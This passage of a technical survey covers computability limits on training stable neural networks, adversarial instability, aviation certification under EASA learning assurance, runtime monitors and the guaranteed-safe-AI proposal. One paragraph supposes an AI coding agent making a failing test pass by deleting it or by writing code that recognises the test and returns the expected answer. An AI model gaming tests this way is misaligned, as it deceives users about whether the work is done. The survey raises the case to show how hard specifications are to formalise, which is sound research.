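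The difficulty arises even for an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the scanner measures a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = c, where both weights are close to 1, and the method picks the image with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. If a₁ is larger than a₂, the answer is (c/a₁, 0), and if a₂ is larger, it is (0, c/a₂). In both cases a trivial linear network turns c into the right image. But an algorithm given only the approximation 1 for both weights cannot determine which is larger. The two possible images are about 1.41c apart, so its output must be off by at least about 0.71c for one of them.

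For c = 0.004 this unavoidable error is 0.0028. Always returning (0.002, 0.002) gives this error, so two correct decimal digits (an error of at most 0.01) are possible but three are not. An algorithm that picks one of the two images by tossing a coin can do better, but only with probability ½.

The general theorem has the same pattern. For every K above 2 and every L, there is a class of problems for which all of the following hold:

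| Correct digits | Can an algorithm compute such a network? |
|---|---|
| K | no, and no randomised algorithm succeeds with a probability above ½ |
| K − 1 | yes, but there is no limit on the training data it may need |
| K − 2 | yes, from at most L training samples |

A large condition number usually means that a problem is sensitive to errors in its input, but the relevant condition numbers are at most 1 for all these problems, so they do not indicate the difficulty.

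An experiment in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* agrees with the theorem. Two kinds of network, trained on three classes of problems with K = 1, 3 and 6, had errors of about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003. In each class the networks reached K − 1 correct digits but not K, and more precise input did not help.

The theorem covers networks that imitate a given optimisation method. A network trained on pairs of measurements and true images has a different task. The theorem also proves only that a difficult class of problems exists for each K, and the problem a real scanner has to solve may not belong to such a class.

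### When training provably succeeds

Colbrook and colleagues then look for conditions that remove the obstacle. Their main condition requires the inequality from the end of the last section to hold only for images with a limited number of large wavelet coefficients at each scale. The full version, called the robust null space property in levels, also covers images that fit this description only approximately. This condition fails in the two-pixel example because the sparse images (c, 0) and (0, c) give almost the same measurement.

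Under this condition, an algorithm can build a stable and accurate network, called a FIRENET (Fast Iterative REstarted NETwork). Each group of layers carries out one step of an optimisation method, which restarts at set intervals to converge faster. The reconstruction error is at most the sum of three terms: a constant times the noise, a constant times the image's distance from the nearest image with few nonzero coefficients, and a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The proof also covers the small errors a computer makes when evaluating the layers.

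For the Fourier measurements of MRI, a suitable random choice of coefficients satisfies the condition with high probability when the images are sparse in Haar wavelets, the simplest kind. FIRENETs also withstood a search for the worst perturbation of the kind that had ruined AUTOMAP's reconstructions. But their weights come from the matrix A and the assumed sparsity rather than example images. The guarantee therefore covers compressed sensing written as a network, but not networks that learn what anatomy looks like from examples.

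### Whether the failures are rare

*The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) argues that such problems arise in practice and not only in contrived examples. It proves the same thresholds for linear programming, one of the most widely used methods in economics and operations research, and reports that standard software fails on simple problems drawn at random from standard distributions. Inexact input is also common, since the matrices used in medical imaging contain irrational numbers.

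Yet the same work explains why people rarely notice this limit. Let δ be the error that compressed sensing tolerates between the image and the data. Under the robust null space property, a fast algorithm can approximate the minimiser to within any error above a certain threshold, but no fast algorithm can do better. The threshold lies between δ/2 and a constant times δ, so for δ = 0.01 it is at least 0.005. The measurements determine the true image only to about the same accuracy, so computing the minimiser more accurately would add little information about the patient.

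Non-computable problems can have many solvable cases. The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, required solving many linear programs numerically with inexact input. No algorithm can decide all such programs, but the proof needed only particular ones.

### Accurate at one size, stable at another

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) applies similar ideas to adversarial perturbations. Its first theorem concerns network size and would hold even if computers handled real numbers exactly.

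The construction uses points with two coordinates between 0 and 1. The correct class depends only on the first coordinate and alternates between 0 and 1 on strips with borders at ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Each of the first 33 strips contains one example, with first coordinates 1/1.5, 1/2.5, 1/3.5 and so on. The second coordinate, x₂, is a tiny value δ for the 16 examples of class 1 and 0 for the 17 of class 0. In these examples x₂ alone is enough to determine the class, so a network with a single hidden neuron, max(0, x₂)/δ, classifies them all correctly.

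Any network with one hidden layer of ten neurons that classifies all 33 examples correctly will misclassify at least 11 of the 16 examples of class 1 if they are moved down by δ. Their correct class stays the same, because it does not depend on the second coordinate, but all 33 examples now lie on a line. Along a line, the network's graph has at most 11 straight pieces, so its predicted class can change at most 11 times, while the correct class changes 32 times. Each wrong prediction accounts for at most two of the 21 missing changes, so there must be at least 11 wrong predictions. They are all among the moved examples, because the network still classifies the other 17 correctly.

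The perturbation can be as small as we like, for example a billionth. A network with 64 hidden neurons can ignore the second coordinate and follow the strips, using two neurons for each border. This network is right at every example and at every point within 0.0004 of an example.

The theorem turns this into a statement about random data. Its premises, in order, are:

1. The correct classification belongs to a certain infinite family of functions like the one above, with at least two input variables.
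2. Someone names a size ε, however small, and the examples come from one of infinitely many distributions that depend on ε.
3. The architecture is any fixed ReLU architecture with hidden layers of widths N₁, …, N_{L−1}.
4. The training and validation examples together number at least

$$C\max\Big\{p^{-3},\;\big[q\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}.$$

Then, with probability above 1 − p, the architecture contains a network that minimises the training loss and classifies every training and validation example correctly. But for every network of this architecture, a single perturbation smaller than ε, changing at most two coordinates, causes wrong answers on at least q of the examples. A network of different dimensions is correct throughout a neighbourhood of every example, and the size of this neighbourhood does not depend on ε.

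Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, penalties on the weights and more data all fail to remove the instability if the architecture is fixed. More data make it worse, because the examples then occupy more strips. They attribute the instability to a feature that correlates with the class but is itself unstable, here the second coordinate. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues have studied such features in experiments, so this part of the construction has a counterpart in real data.

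The fourth premise limits how far the theorem applies to deep networks in use. If q = 1 and the unspecified constant C is ignored, the theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons from about 32,000 examples. For ten such layers the number is 10^45, more than any data set will contain. Engineers also choose larger networks when they have more data, as the theorem requires for stability. The theorem does not establish that training a larger network would find the stable solution, because the second coordinate would still allow an easier one.

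### Minimisers that no algorithm can compute

In the second theorem of Bastounis and colleagues, the input is again inexact. An algorithm receives the coordinates of the training examples only to the accuracy it requests, and it has to calculate the values that a loss-minimising network takes on those examples.

For the same 33 examples and ten-neuron architecture, some network fits every label if δ is positive, however small, but if δ is zero, all the examples lie on a line and every network misses at least one label by ½ or more. An algorithm that has received only zeros for the second coordinates cannot distinguish these cases, yet it must return an answer after finitely many requests. The correct values in the two cases differ by about ½ or more at some example, so the algorithm's answer is wrong by about ¼ in one of them.

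The general statement covers every ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer and every training set size from 3(N₁+1)⋯(N_{L−1}+1) upwards, which is 33 here. It assumes that a small loss guarantees small errors on all the examples. For any randomised algorithm and any probability p below ½, there are infinitely many training sets, with well-separated examples, for which a minimising network exists but the algorithm's values are off by nearly ¼ with probability above p. The proof allows algorithms far more powerful than gradient descent, so local minima are not the cause of the failure.

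In the journal version of *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) link this result to the threshold on correct digits. In both cases, a rough approximation is easy to compute, but computing one beyond a certain accuracy is impossible.

The result is weaker in practice than it sounds. The problem includes the correct labels, so an algorithm could simply return them and give correct answers on these examples. By the theorem's standard, this algorithm fails only on training sets that the architecture cannot fit. The example rules out an algorithm that can always tell from inexact data whether an architecture is large enough. This still limits anyone who wants to prove that training has reached the lowest possible loss.

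### No solver, or no way to learn it

Boche and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a Type 1 failure, no computable solver exists, as with the classifier that jumps at ½. In a Type 2 failure, a computable solver exists, but no algorithm can find it from data.

They prove that training suffers from Type 2 failure even when the data come from a network with the same architecture as the one being trained. The result holds for ReLU and any other common activation, provided the first hidden layer has at least three neurons. For every learning algorithm, number of examples n and distance ε, there is a computable network such that, whichever n examples of its behaviour the algorithm receives, it returns weights more than ε away from every set of weights that produces that network's function.

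A three-neuron spike with height h and half-width h² shows why. As h shrinks, the spike approaches the zero function, but its slope, 1/h, grows without limit, and so must its weights. The training data for the spike and for the zero function differ by at most h at any input. A computable learning algorithm is continuous, so for small h it returns nearly the same weights for both, and these cannot be near the huge weights of the spike. The algorithm fails even when the samples hit the spike, unlike in the section on sampling, where the obstacle was that the samples missed a tall spike.

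The failure is in computing the weights and the exact function, and a user may need neither. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related result, that no algorithm can always find loss-minimising weights for a certain shallow architecture. It includes the same caveat, because weights that are far apart can produce nearly the same outputs.

If we allow an error of ε on the training examples, Type 2 failure disappears in this setting. An algorithm can list all networks of the architecture with rational weights, test them one after another, and stop at the first that fits the examples to within ε. It always stops, because some network in the list is close enough to the one that generated the data. If the weights have a known bound, the guarantee extends to a neighbourhood of every example, so examples on a fine enough grid cover the whole domain.

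Boche and colleagues present this algorithm as a theoretical device. Even for the two-neuron tent network, trying 1,000 values for each of the seven parameters gives 10^21 candidates. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the dimension (the curse of dimensionality).

### Why an algorithm cannot always detect its own failures

Where an answer may be wrong, it would be useful to have an exit flag, a signal that indicates whether the calculation succeeded. Suppose a computable function f̂ approximates f, and the flag is 1 if the error at x is below ε and 0 otherwise.

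The flag is itself a classifier with two classes. If the inputs fill a connected region, such as a cube, the only computable classifiers are constant, so a computable flag must have the same value for every input. If it is always 0, the approximation is useless. If it is always 1, f̂ is accurate everywhere, so f already had a good computable approximation. A perfect flag is therefore impossible when we would need one.

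A one-sided flag may still exist, meaning an algorithm that confirms when an approximation is accurate but may never stop when it isn't. For example, the smooth function (2/π) arctan x approximates the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The error is below 0.1 when |x| is above about 6.3, and an algorithm can confirm this for every such x. For linear programming, Bastounis and colleagues prove that checking is harder than solving. Even with access to accurate solutions, no algorithm can always decide whether another algorithm's answer has K correct digits.

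Boche and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will ask for help whenever the limits of computation affect its decision. They add that it is unclear how much these limits matter in practice, and that statistical tests may have to replace strict guarantees.

When the boundary is known, an imperfect flag works almost as well as a perfect one. For the classifier that jumps at ½, a program can measure x to within 0.0001 and call a human if the result lies within 0.001 of ½. This program always stops and never gives a wrong answer. Near the edge of the warning zone, two valid measurements of the same input may lead to different decisions about calling a human, so the program does not compute a function of x and the theorem does not rule it out. But nobody can write down the boundary between scans with and without a tumour, so it is much harder to decide when such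 a program should call a human.

### Rounding the problem

In practice, data are often already rounded. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR picture is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^7398 possible pictures. Because this number is finite, an algorithm could in principle look up the answer in a table. Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of whole-number inputs is computable. A computer can test whether two whole numbers are equal, but it cannot do this for two real numbers it knows only through approximations.

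Rounding also helps with training. If the weights and data are whole numbers, there is an algorithm that always finds a network reproducing the training examples exactly. For each network, there is also a data set from which the algorithm recovers the network's whole function. The same is true of numbers with a fixed number of decimal places, since changing the units turns them into whole numbers. Infinite sets of whole numbers can still cause Type 1 failure, but these failures are much rarer than on the real line.

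Rounding a problem's inputs can introduce errors that no algorithm can always detect. Suppose a device rounds x to two decimal places before comparing it with ½. It rounds 0.496 to 0.50 and accepts it, although the correct answer is to reject it. To find out whether rounding has changed the answer for a given x, we would have to determine which side of ½ x is on, and no algorithm can always do that. Boche and colleagues prove that, for every non-computable function f of one variable and every small enough ε, no algorithm can decide for every x whether rounding x changes f(x) by less than ε.

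How much this matters depends on the task. If the correct answer is whatever label a radiologist gives to the stored image, the problem is already finite. If it depends on a continuous quantity, such as whether two aircraft are closer than a legal minimum, the rounded problem only approximates the real one. In the example, errors occur only for inputs between 0.495 and 0.5. Finer rounding makes such errors rarer but never rules them out.

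### The cost of training at finite precision

A finite problem is computable, but the computation may take too long. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies how hard it is to train a network whose weights have a limited number of digits. The problem is to decide whether any permitted weights bring the training loss down to a given target, for a given architecture and data set.

When the weights are exact real numbers, this question is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial inequalities has a solution, even with one hidden layer. Weights that solve it may have no short description, so even checking them may be slow. When the weights have a limited number of digits, the difficulty for deep networks depends on the activation. For ReLU and other activations made of straight pieces, the question is NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks, so given weights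 can be checked quickly. For deep networks with polynomial activations, such as t², training is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. There is probably no fast algorithm even for finding the sign of one derivative of the loss, which determines which way gradient descent moves a weight.

The number of digits explains the difference. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, squaring again gives 0.6561, and the number of decimal places doubles each time, so 30 squaring layers produce about a billion decimal places. A ReLU layer that multiplies by 0.9 adds only one decimal place, so 30 of these layers produce 30 decimal places.

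Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that this may help explain why engineers like ReLU. The evidence for that is thin, because real hardware rounds after every operation, and they show that with such rounding, one step of gradient descent takes a reasonable time for smooth activations too. Their strongest hardness result also uses an unusual loss function, although they prove a slightly weaker one for a standard loss. Like other results of this kind, the theorems concern the worst case, so they do not contradict the fact that training usually reaches a low loss in practice.

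Finite precision can make learning harder. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe a problem that can be learned from a fixed number of training examples when values are exact, but rounding the values to q bits makes the required number of examples grow at least in proportion to q.

### Whether analogue hardware would help

If the problem comes from digital approximation, a machine that worked directly with real numbers might avoid it. Boche and colleagues note that theoretical models of such machines can overcome some of these limits and could in principle provide guarantees that digital computers cannot. For example, an idealised machine that compares real numbers exactly can compute the classifier that jumps at ½. No commercial computer can do this, and researchers dispute whether anyone could build one that does.

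The theorems of Colbrook and colleagues and of Bastounis and colleagues also apply to the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealised computer that adds, multiplies and compares real numbers without error but receives its input through approximations. Colbrook and colleagues' theorem even covers hypothetical machines that could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. An analogue device would therefore need exact input as well as exact arithmetic to escape these theorems. A circuit that represents numbers as voltages has thermal noise, and if the noise is a microvolt, the circuit cannot reliably distinguish half a volt from a voltage a tenth of a microvolt lower. Analogue chips may save time or energy, but the argument that they would restore the missing guarantees depends on a precision that no physical measurement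 has.

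## What safety-critical certification asks for, and what theory supplies

Mathematicians ask what they can prove about a given network, while an aviation regulator starts from a hazard and asks how rare it must be. For large aeroplanes, engineers must show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft will happen less often than about once per billion flight hours.

Developers of ordinary software follow a prescribed process instead of demonstrating such a rate by testing. The process is stricter the worse the consequences of a fault would be. They write requirements, trace every piece of code to a requirement, and test the code against each one. This does not work for a trained network, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed an alternative called learning assurance.

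### Learning assurance

The approach grew out of Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. The first ended in March 2020 and worked through the example of a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway. The second ended in 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the development process as a W. Ordinary development follows a V, with engineers breaking down requirements on the left and verifying the finished parts on the right. In the W, they first collect data, train the network and check it on a test set. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because rounding the weights or changing the processor can alter the network's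 behaviour. Any guarantee for the trained network must still hold after this conversion.

EASA turned the process into a list of objectives in a concept paper, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2), and it excludes networks that go on learning in service. Several objectives correspond to branches of the theory:

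| Objective | What the applicant should do | Related theory |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | bounds on the average error |
| LM-11 | analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for example when data points change | algorithmic stability |
| LM-12 | verify the trained network's stability over the whole operational design domain | Lipschitz bounds and certificates |
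| LM-13 | verify robustness in adverse conditions | verification tools, adversarial attacks |
| LM-14 | check the bounds from LM-04 on the test set | bounds for a network fixed in advance |

The operational design domain is the set of operating conditions for which a system is specified and approved, such as daylight landings on paved runways in visibility above five kilometres.

EASA's July slides (2024) use "guarantees" in LM-04 where the concept paper uses "bounds", which makes little mathematical difference. Neither version sets a maximum for the bound, so even a proof that the error rate is at most 60% would be quantifiable. The required performance depends on how the network is used, and the applicant has to justify it in the safety assessment.

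LM-14 can expose a faulty bound. A test error far above the bound probably means that the training data came from a different distribution or that the proof contains a mistake. But a bound can be wrong even when the test error is below it, as happened with the flawed bound for ImageNet classifiers.

LM-12 goes furthest beyond current theory. A certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input, but the applicant must cover every condition in the operational design domain. EASA accepts test cases for this, including ones for ordinary conditions and for unusual conditions at the domain's edges. For LM-13, it calls formal methods promising but says they appear limited to local evaluations.

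### What the projects found about usable bounds

Drawing on the first CoDANN report, EASA warns in connection with LM-04 that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It does not rule out that applicants could use sharper bounds in the future. In the meantime, it points to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the network's complexity but need a large test set. This agrees with the earlier comparison between training-based bounds and a plain test.

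EASA then commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with 1.475 million euros from the EU. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis tried methods on small public data sets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions using the ACAS Xu networks.

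Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in the final summary of the *MLEAP* project that generalisation bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks, but that the bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better score tends to do worse on new data.

The project's results on data are more troubling, because every bound assumes that the data represent the conditions of use. A tighter bound would not help an applicant who cannot show that they do. The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. No method it tested could isolate even a subset of these factors, and all the methods needed an expert to interpret their results.

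Galibert and colleagues also ask what 95% accuracy means when nobody knows how the errors are distributed. A detector that finds every dent but misses every lightning strike is 95% accurate if lightning strikes make up 5% of all damage. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations and conformal prediction, and combining formal methods with sampling.

### From guidance to law

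The concept paper offers applicants non-binding guidance. EASA took the first step towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped develop the notice included the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. The consultation closed in February 2026.

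NPA 2025-07 sets out a generic framework. A second notice would apply it to the regulations of particular aviation domains, and Bailey (2025) reported that it was due in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first notice among its recent work but did not mention a second. In June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

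Article 15 is the part of the AI Act closest to the theorems. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use redundancy and backup plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require a proof. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage.

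These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI built into products under Annex I, such as medical devices, as IntuitionLabs explains.

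Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's rules will therefore need to define "appropriate level" more precisely, since they already include permitted failure rates.

### Three billion hours without a failure

How much testing would it take to demonstrate such a rate directly? Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of the other hours. The probability of no failure in n hours is (1 − p)^n. If we observe none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 0.05:

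$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac3n .$$

The required test time is therefore about three divided by the permitted rate. Aviation guidance for large aeroplanes distinguishes three main classes of dangerous failure:

| Class of failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 |
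| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |

A fleet of 100 test systems could cover the last row in about four months. For the first row, 25,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 40 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the software restarts the count. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. The difficulty is therefore not unique to neural networks, but engineers can at least inspect the logic of traditional software.

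Generalisation bounds do not shorten the test. Most of the margins in the section on unseen data were several percentage points, more than ten million times as large as one in a billion. Reducing the margin to one in a billion with Hoeffding's inequality takes 1.5 × 10^18 independent examples.

If the network makes no errors on its training data, the compression argument gives a better bound. A network with risk R classifies n independent examples correctly with a probability of at most e^{−nR}. Allowing a network with a description of K bits a failure probability of δ·2^{−K}, as before, gives

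$$R \le \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 8,000 bits and 95% confidence, the numerator is about 5,550 instead of 3. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a billion from the training data therefore takes 5.5 trillion examples, about 1,850 times as many as a separate test needs.

These bounds also give error rates per example, while the permitted rates are per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second supplies 36,000 an hour, so a network that misreads one picture in a million would make an error about every 28 hours. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the system handles the error. Successive pictures are also not independent. A hundred hours of video contain 3.6 million pictures, but they may show only a few dozen runways in a few kinds of weather. An applicant who puts n = 3.6 million into a bound would get a margin that is far too small.

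### How the rest of the system carries the load

A network therefore cannot support a rate of one in a billion by itself, and the rest of the aircraft has to make its failures harmless. One way is to combine several pictures. If the network misses the runway in 5% of pictures, and the misses are independent, it will miss the runway in six successive pictures only once in 64 million times. But if low sun causes the error, the next five pictures will probably show the same glare. Cima and colleagues therefore treat combining a network with tracking software as a separate topic, which includes how to categorise errors and measure uncertainty.

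Adding a second system runs into the same problem. Let each of two systems fail with probability p per hour, and let a fraction β of these failures have a cause that affects both. They fail together with a probability of roughly

$$p^2 + \beta p .$$

For p = 3 × 10^−5 and β = 0, this is just below one in a billion. If 1% of the failures have a common cause, it rises to 300 times the permitted rate. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on the same pictures are likely to share weaknesses too. A camera and a satellite receiver have less in common, so their failures are more plausibly independent.

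A runtime monitor watches the network during operation and hands control to a pilot or a simpler system when something looks wrong. If the network fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss only one failure in a million if the combined system is to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Establishing this by testing would require the monitor to catch three million network failures without missing any. The monitor therefore has to be simple enough for engineers to verify by other means.

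Engineers can sometimes guarantee safety without proving anything about the network. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control software, they first design a simple backup controller and prove that it keeps the vehicle safe when it starts from any state in some set S. A state might consist of position and speed. At each time step, a monitor calculates where the network's command could take the vehicle in the worst case. If the vehicle would certainly still be in S, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The vehicle starts in S, so by induction it never reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it safe. This method could keep a drone with an untrusted network inside a permitted area.

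The proof assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the vehicle's state, so networks that interpret camera images are harder to protect than networks that issue commands. If the network is the only source for the runway's position, the monitor cannot check the network's estimate. If the monitor also has a satellite position and a runway database, it can compute a second estimate and abort the landing when the two differ too much. Any such check also produces some false alarms, and a system that needlessly aborted one landing in ten would be of little use.

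EASA similarly proposes that AI tools used on the ground by aviation organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. It also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people can trust a system too much or too little.

### When the conditions change

All the calculations so far assume that the test conditions match those in service. According to Cima and colleagues, any guarantee on unseen data requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. A departure from that distribution is called distribution shift. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Shai Ben-David and colleagues, 2010) describes how much it can increase a model's error.

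Let h be a trained classifier with two classes. Write $R_S(h)$ for its risk on the source distribution, from which the training data came, and $R_T(h)$ for its risk on the target distribution in service. Suppose that g is the classifier in the same architecture with the smallest sum of the two risks, and call this sum λ. In service, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree, so

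$$R_T(h) \le R_T(g) + P_T(h \ne g) .$$

Let D be the largest amount by which the probability that two classifiers disagree can change between source and target, over all pairs in the architecture. Then $P_T(h \ne g)$ is at most $P_S(h \ne g) + D$. On the source, h and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P_S(h \ne g)$ is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(g)$. Together these inequalities give

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + D + \lambda .$$

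An engineer can estimate the source risk from labelled training or test data, and D from unlabelled pictures taken in service. But λ depends on the correct labels for the in-service pictures, which the engineer does not have.

Suppose a network uses radar data to classify whether two aircraft are too close, and the legal minimum distance changes from five nautical miles to three. The distribution of the radar data stays the same, so D is zero. If the distance lies between three and five miles in 4% of cases, no classifier can be right under both rules in those cases, and λ is 4%. A network that had an error of 1% under the old rule may have an error of 5% under the new one, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the increase.

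D is also a problem for large networks. If the source consists of daytime pictures and the target of night-time ones, a large architecture can probably represent both h and a classifier that agrees with h on every source picture and disagrees with it on every target picture. D is then 1, and the bound is vacuous even if h works perfectly well at night.

Engineers address this problem by defining an operational design domain. The applicant lists the permitted conditions and tests each of them, instead of bounding the effect of an arbitrary change. Suppose 1% of the test pictures show snow and the overall error is 1%. All the errors could be in the snow pictures, so on a winter route with snow in 20% of pictures, the error could reach 20%. If separate tests show that the error is at most 1% both with and without snow, the average is at most 1% for any mixture of the two.

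The number of tests grows quickly when each combination of conditions is tested separately. Five kinds of weather, four of lighting, six runway surfaces and ten distances make 1,200 combinations. Showing an error rate of at most 1% in every combination, with 95% confidence jointly, takes about 1,000 error-free tests in each, or 1.2 million in total. This is feasible with simulated images, but then one has to show that the simulator resembles reality.

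Conditions can also differ in ways that nobody has listed. EASA notes in the concept paper that it is impossible to codify every background an image might have. It therefore describes a discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the data fit the expected distribution. Engineers can test the discriminator on unusual data they have thought of, such as pictures taken in fog or through a dirty lens. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the unusual inputs, no algorithm can always learn to recognise them. The monitor can enforce the listed limits reliably, but for everything else it depends on engineers' judgement about what might go wrong.

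### "Detect the runway" has no formula

A proof needs a precise statement of what the system should do. Engineers could write the requirements for ACAS Xu as inequalities between distances, angles and speeds. A camera system that detects runways would need a definition of which possible images show a runway, and where, but nobody has one. With such a definition, engineers could program the system directly instead of training a network.

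Human labels are the usual substitute. As with the safety judges, the guarantee then applies to agreement with the labels, which include people's decisions about borderline cases, such as a closed runway under snow.

In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry suggest that engineers should specify the whole system instead. Engineers can state precisely that an aircraft must stay within five metres of the centre line, but not what it means to recognise the centre line. To prove that the aircraft meets this requirement, they must know which images the camera can produce at each position. In 2021, Sydney Katz, Mykel Kochenderfer and others addressed this by training a network to generate the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its position and heading. They joined it to the network that steers and verified the two together. The proof covers every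 image the first network can generate, but not a real image with a shadow or vehicle that the network never learned to generate.

Instructions to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, are harder still to formalise. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a failing software test pass and to stay within the task given. Deleting the test would satisfy the literal request. A rule that lists the files the agent may change can forbid this, and a computer can enforce it. But the agent could also use only the permitted files to write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Whether that is within the task depends on what the user wanted, and there is no agreed formula for that.

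### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to extend proofs of this kind to very capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

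The guarantee need not be absolute. If π is the system's way of choosing actions, and the world model allows for a set of possible worlds $\mathcal M$, the proof could establish that

$$P_M(\text{specification holds} \mid \pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } M \in \mathcal M .$$

A larger set allows for more ignorance about the world but makes the inequality harder to prove. An untrusted AI may write both the plan and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Only the checker, the world model and the specification have to be trustworthy. During operation, a monitor would compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback if the two don't match. The Simplex architecture applies the same idea on a small scale, using a model of the vehicle's motion and a specification about its position.

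The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that we should not expect strong guarantees about the physical world. A model of a drone's flight may be accurate enough, but proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body that nobody has. Even with a perfect model, one would have to measure the starting conditions and check that the installed machine matches the one in the proof.

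Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to such criticism in 2025. She and her colleagues do not claim that a complete model of the world is needed, and they allow the model to be uncertain where knowledge is lacking. This is a good answer for bounded tasks such as controlling a power grid, where engineers already use models with known errors. It is less convincing for a general assistant. If the set of possible worlds includes everything that the assistant's answers could cause people to do, hardly any useful behaviour will satisfy the inequality in all of them. If the set is smaller, the proof depends on an assumption that the available data cannot confirm, like λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

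Specifications also become harder to write as tasks become more general. A specification of "cause no harm", for example, would have to distinguish a surgeon's cut from an attacker's. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with narrower specifications. Their proposal is therefore most promising for limited tasks with measurable states and a safe fallback, where aviation already uses something similar.

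### Guarantees that reach large language models

EASA did not write its objectives for large language models, which Issue 02 leaves to later versions of the concept paper. In September 2026, EASA still listed these models among emerging technologies for discussion. Some published guarantees do apply to language models. Those from learning theory limit the average error of compressed or distilled versions on data from a fixed source, as the section on unseen data described. Others concern a single answer or the software around the model.

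Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to factual accuracy in 2024. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes those below a threshold. It sets the threshold using earlier questions for which people have checked every claim. For a new question from the same distribution, the remaining claims are all correct with probability at least, say, 90%. The method can meet this guarantee by removing nearly every claim, and the 90% is again only an average.

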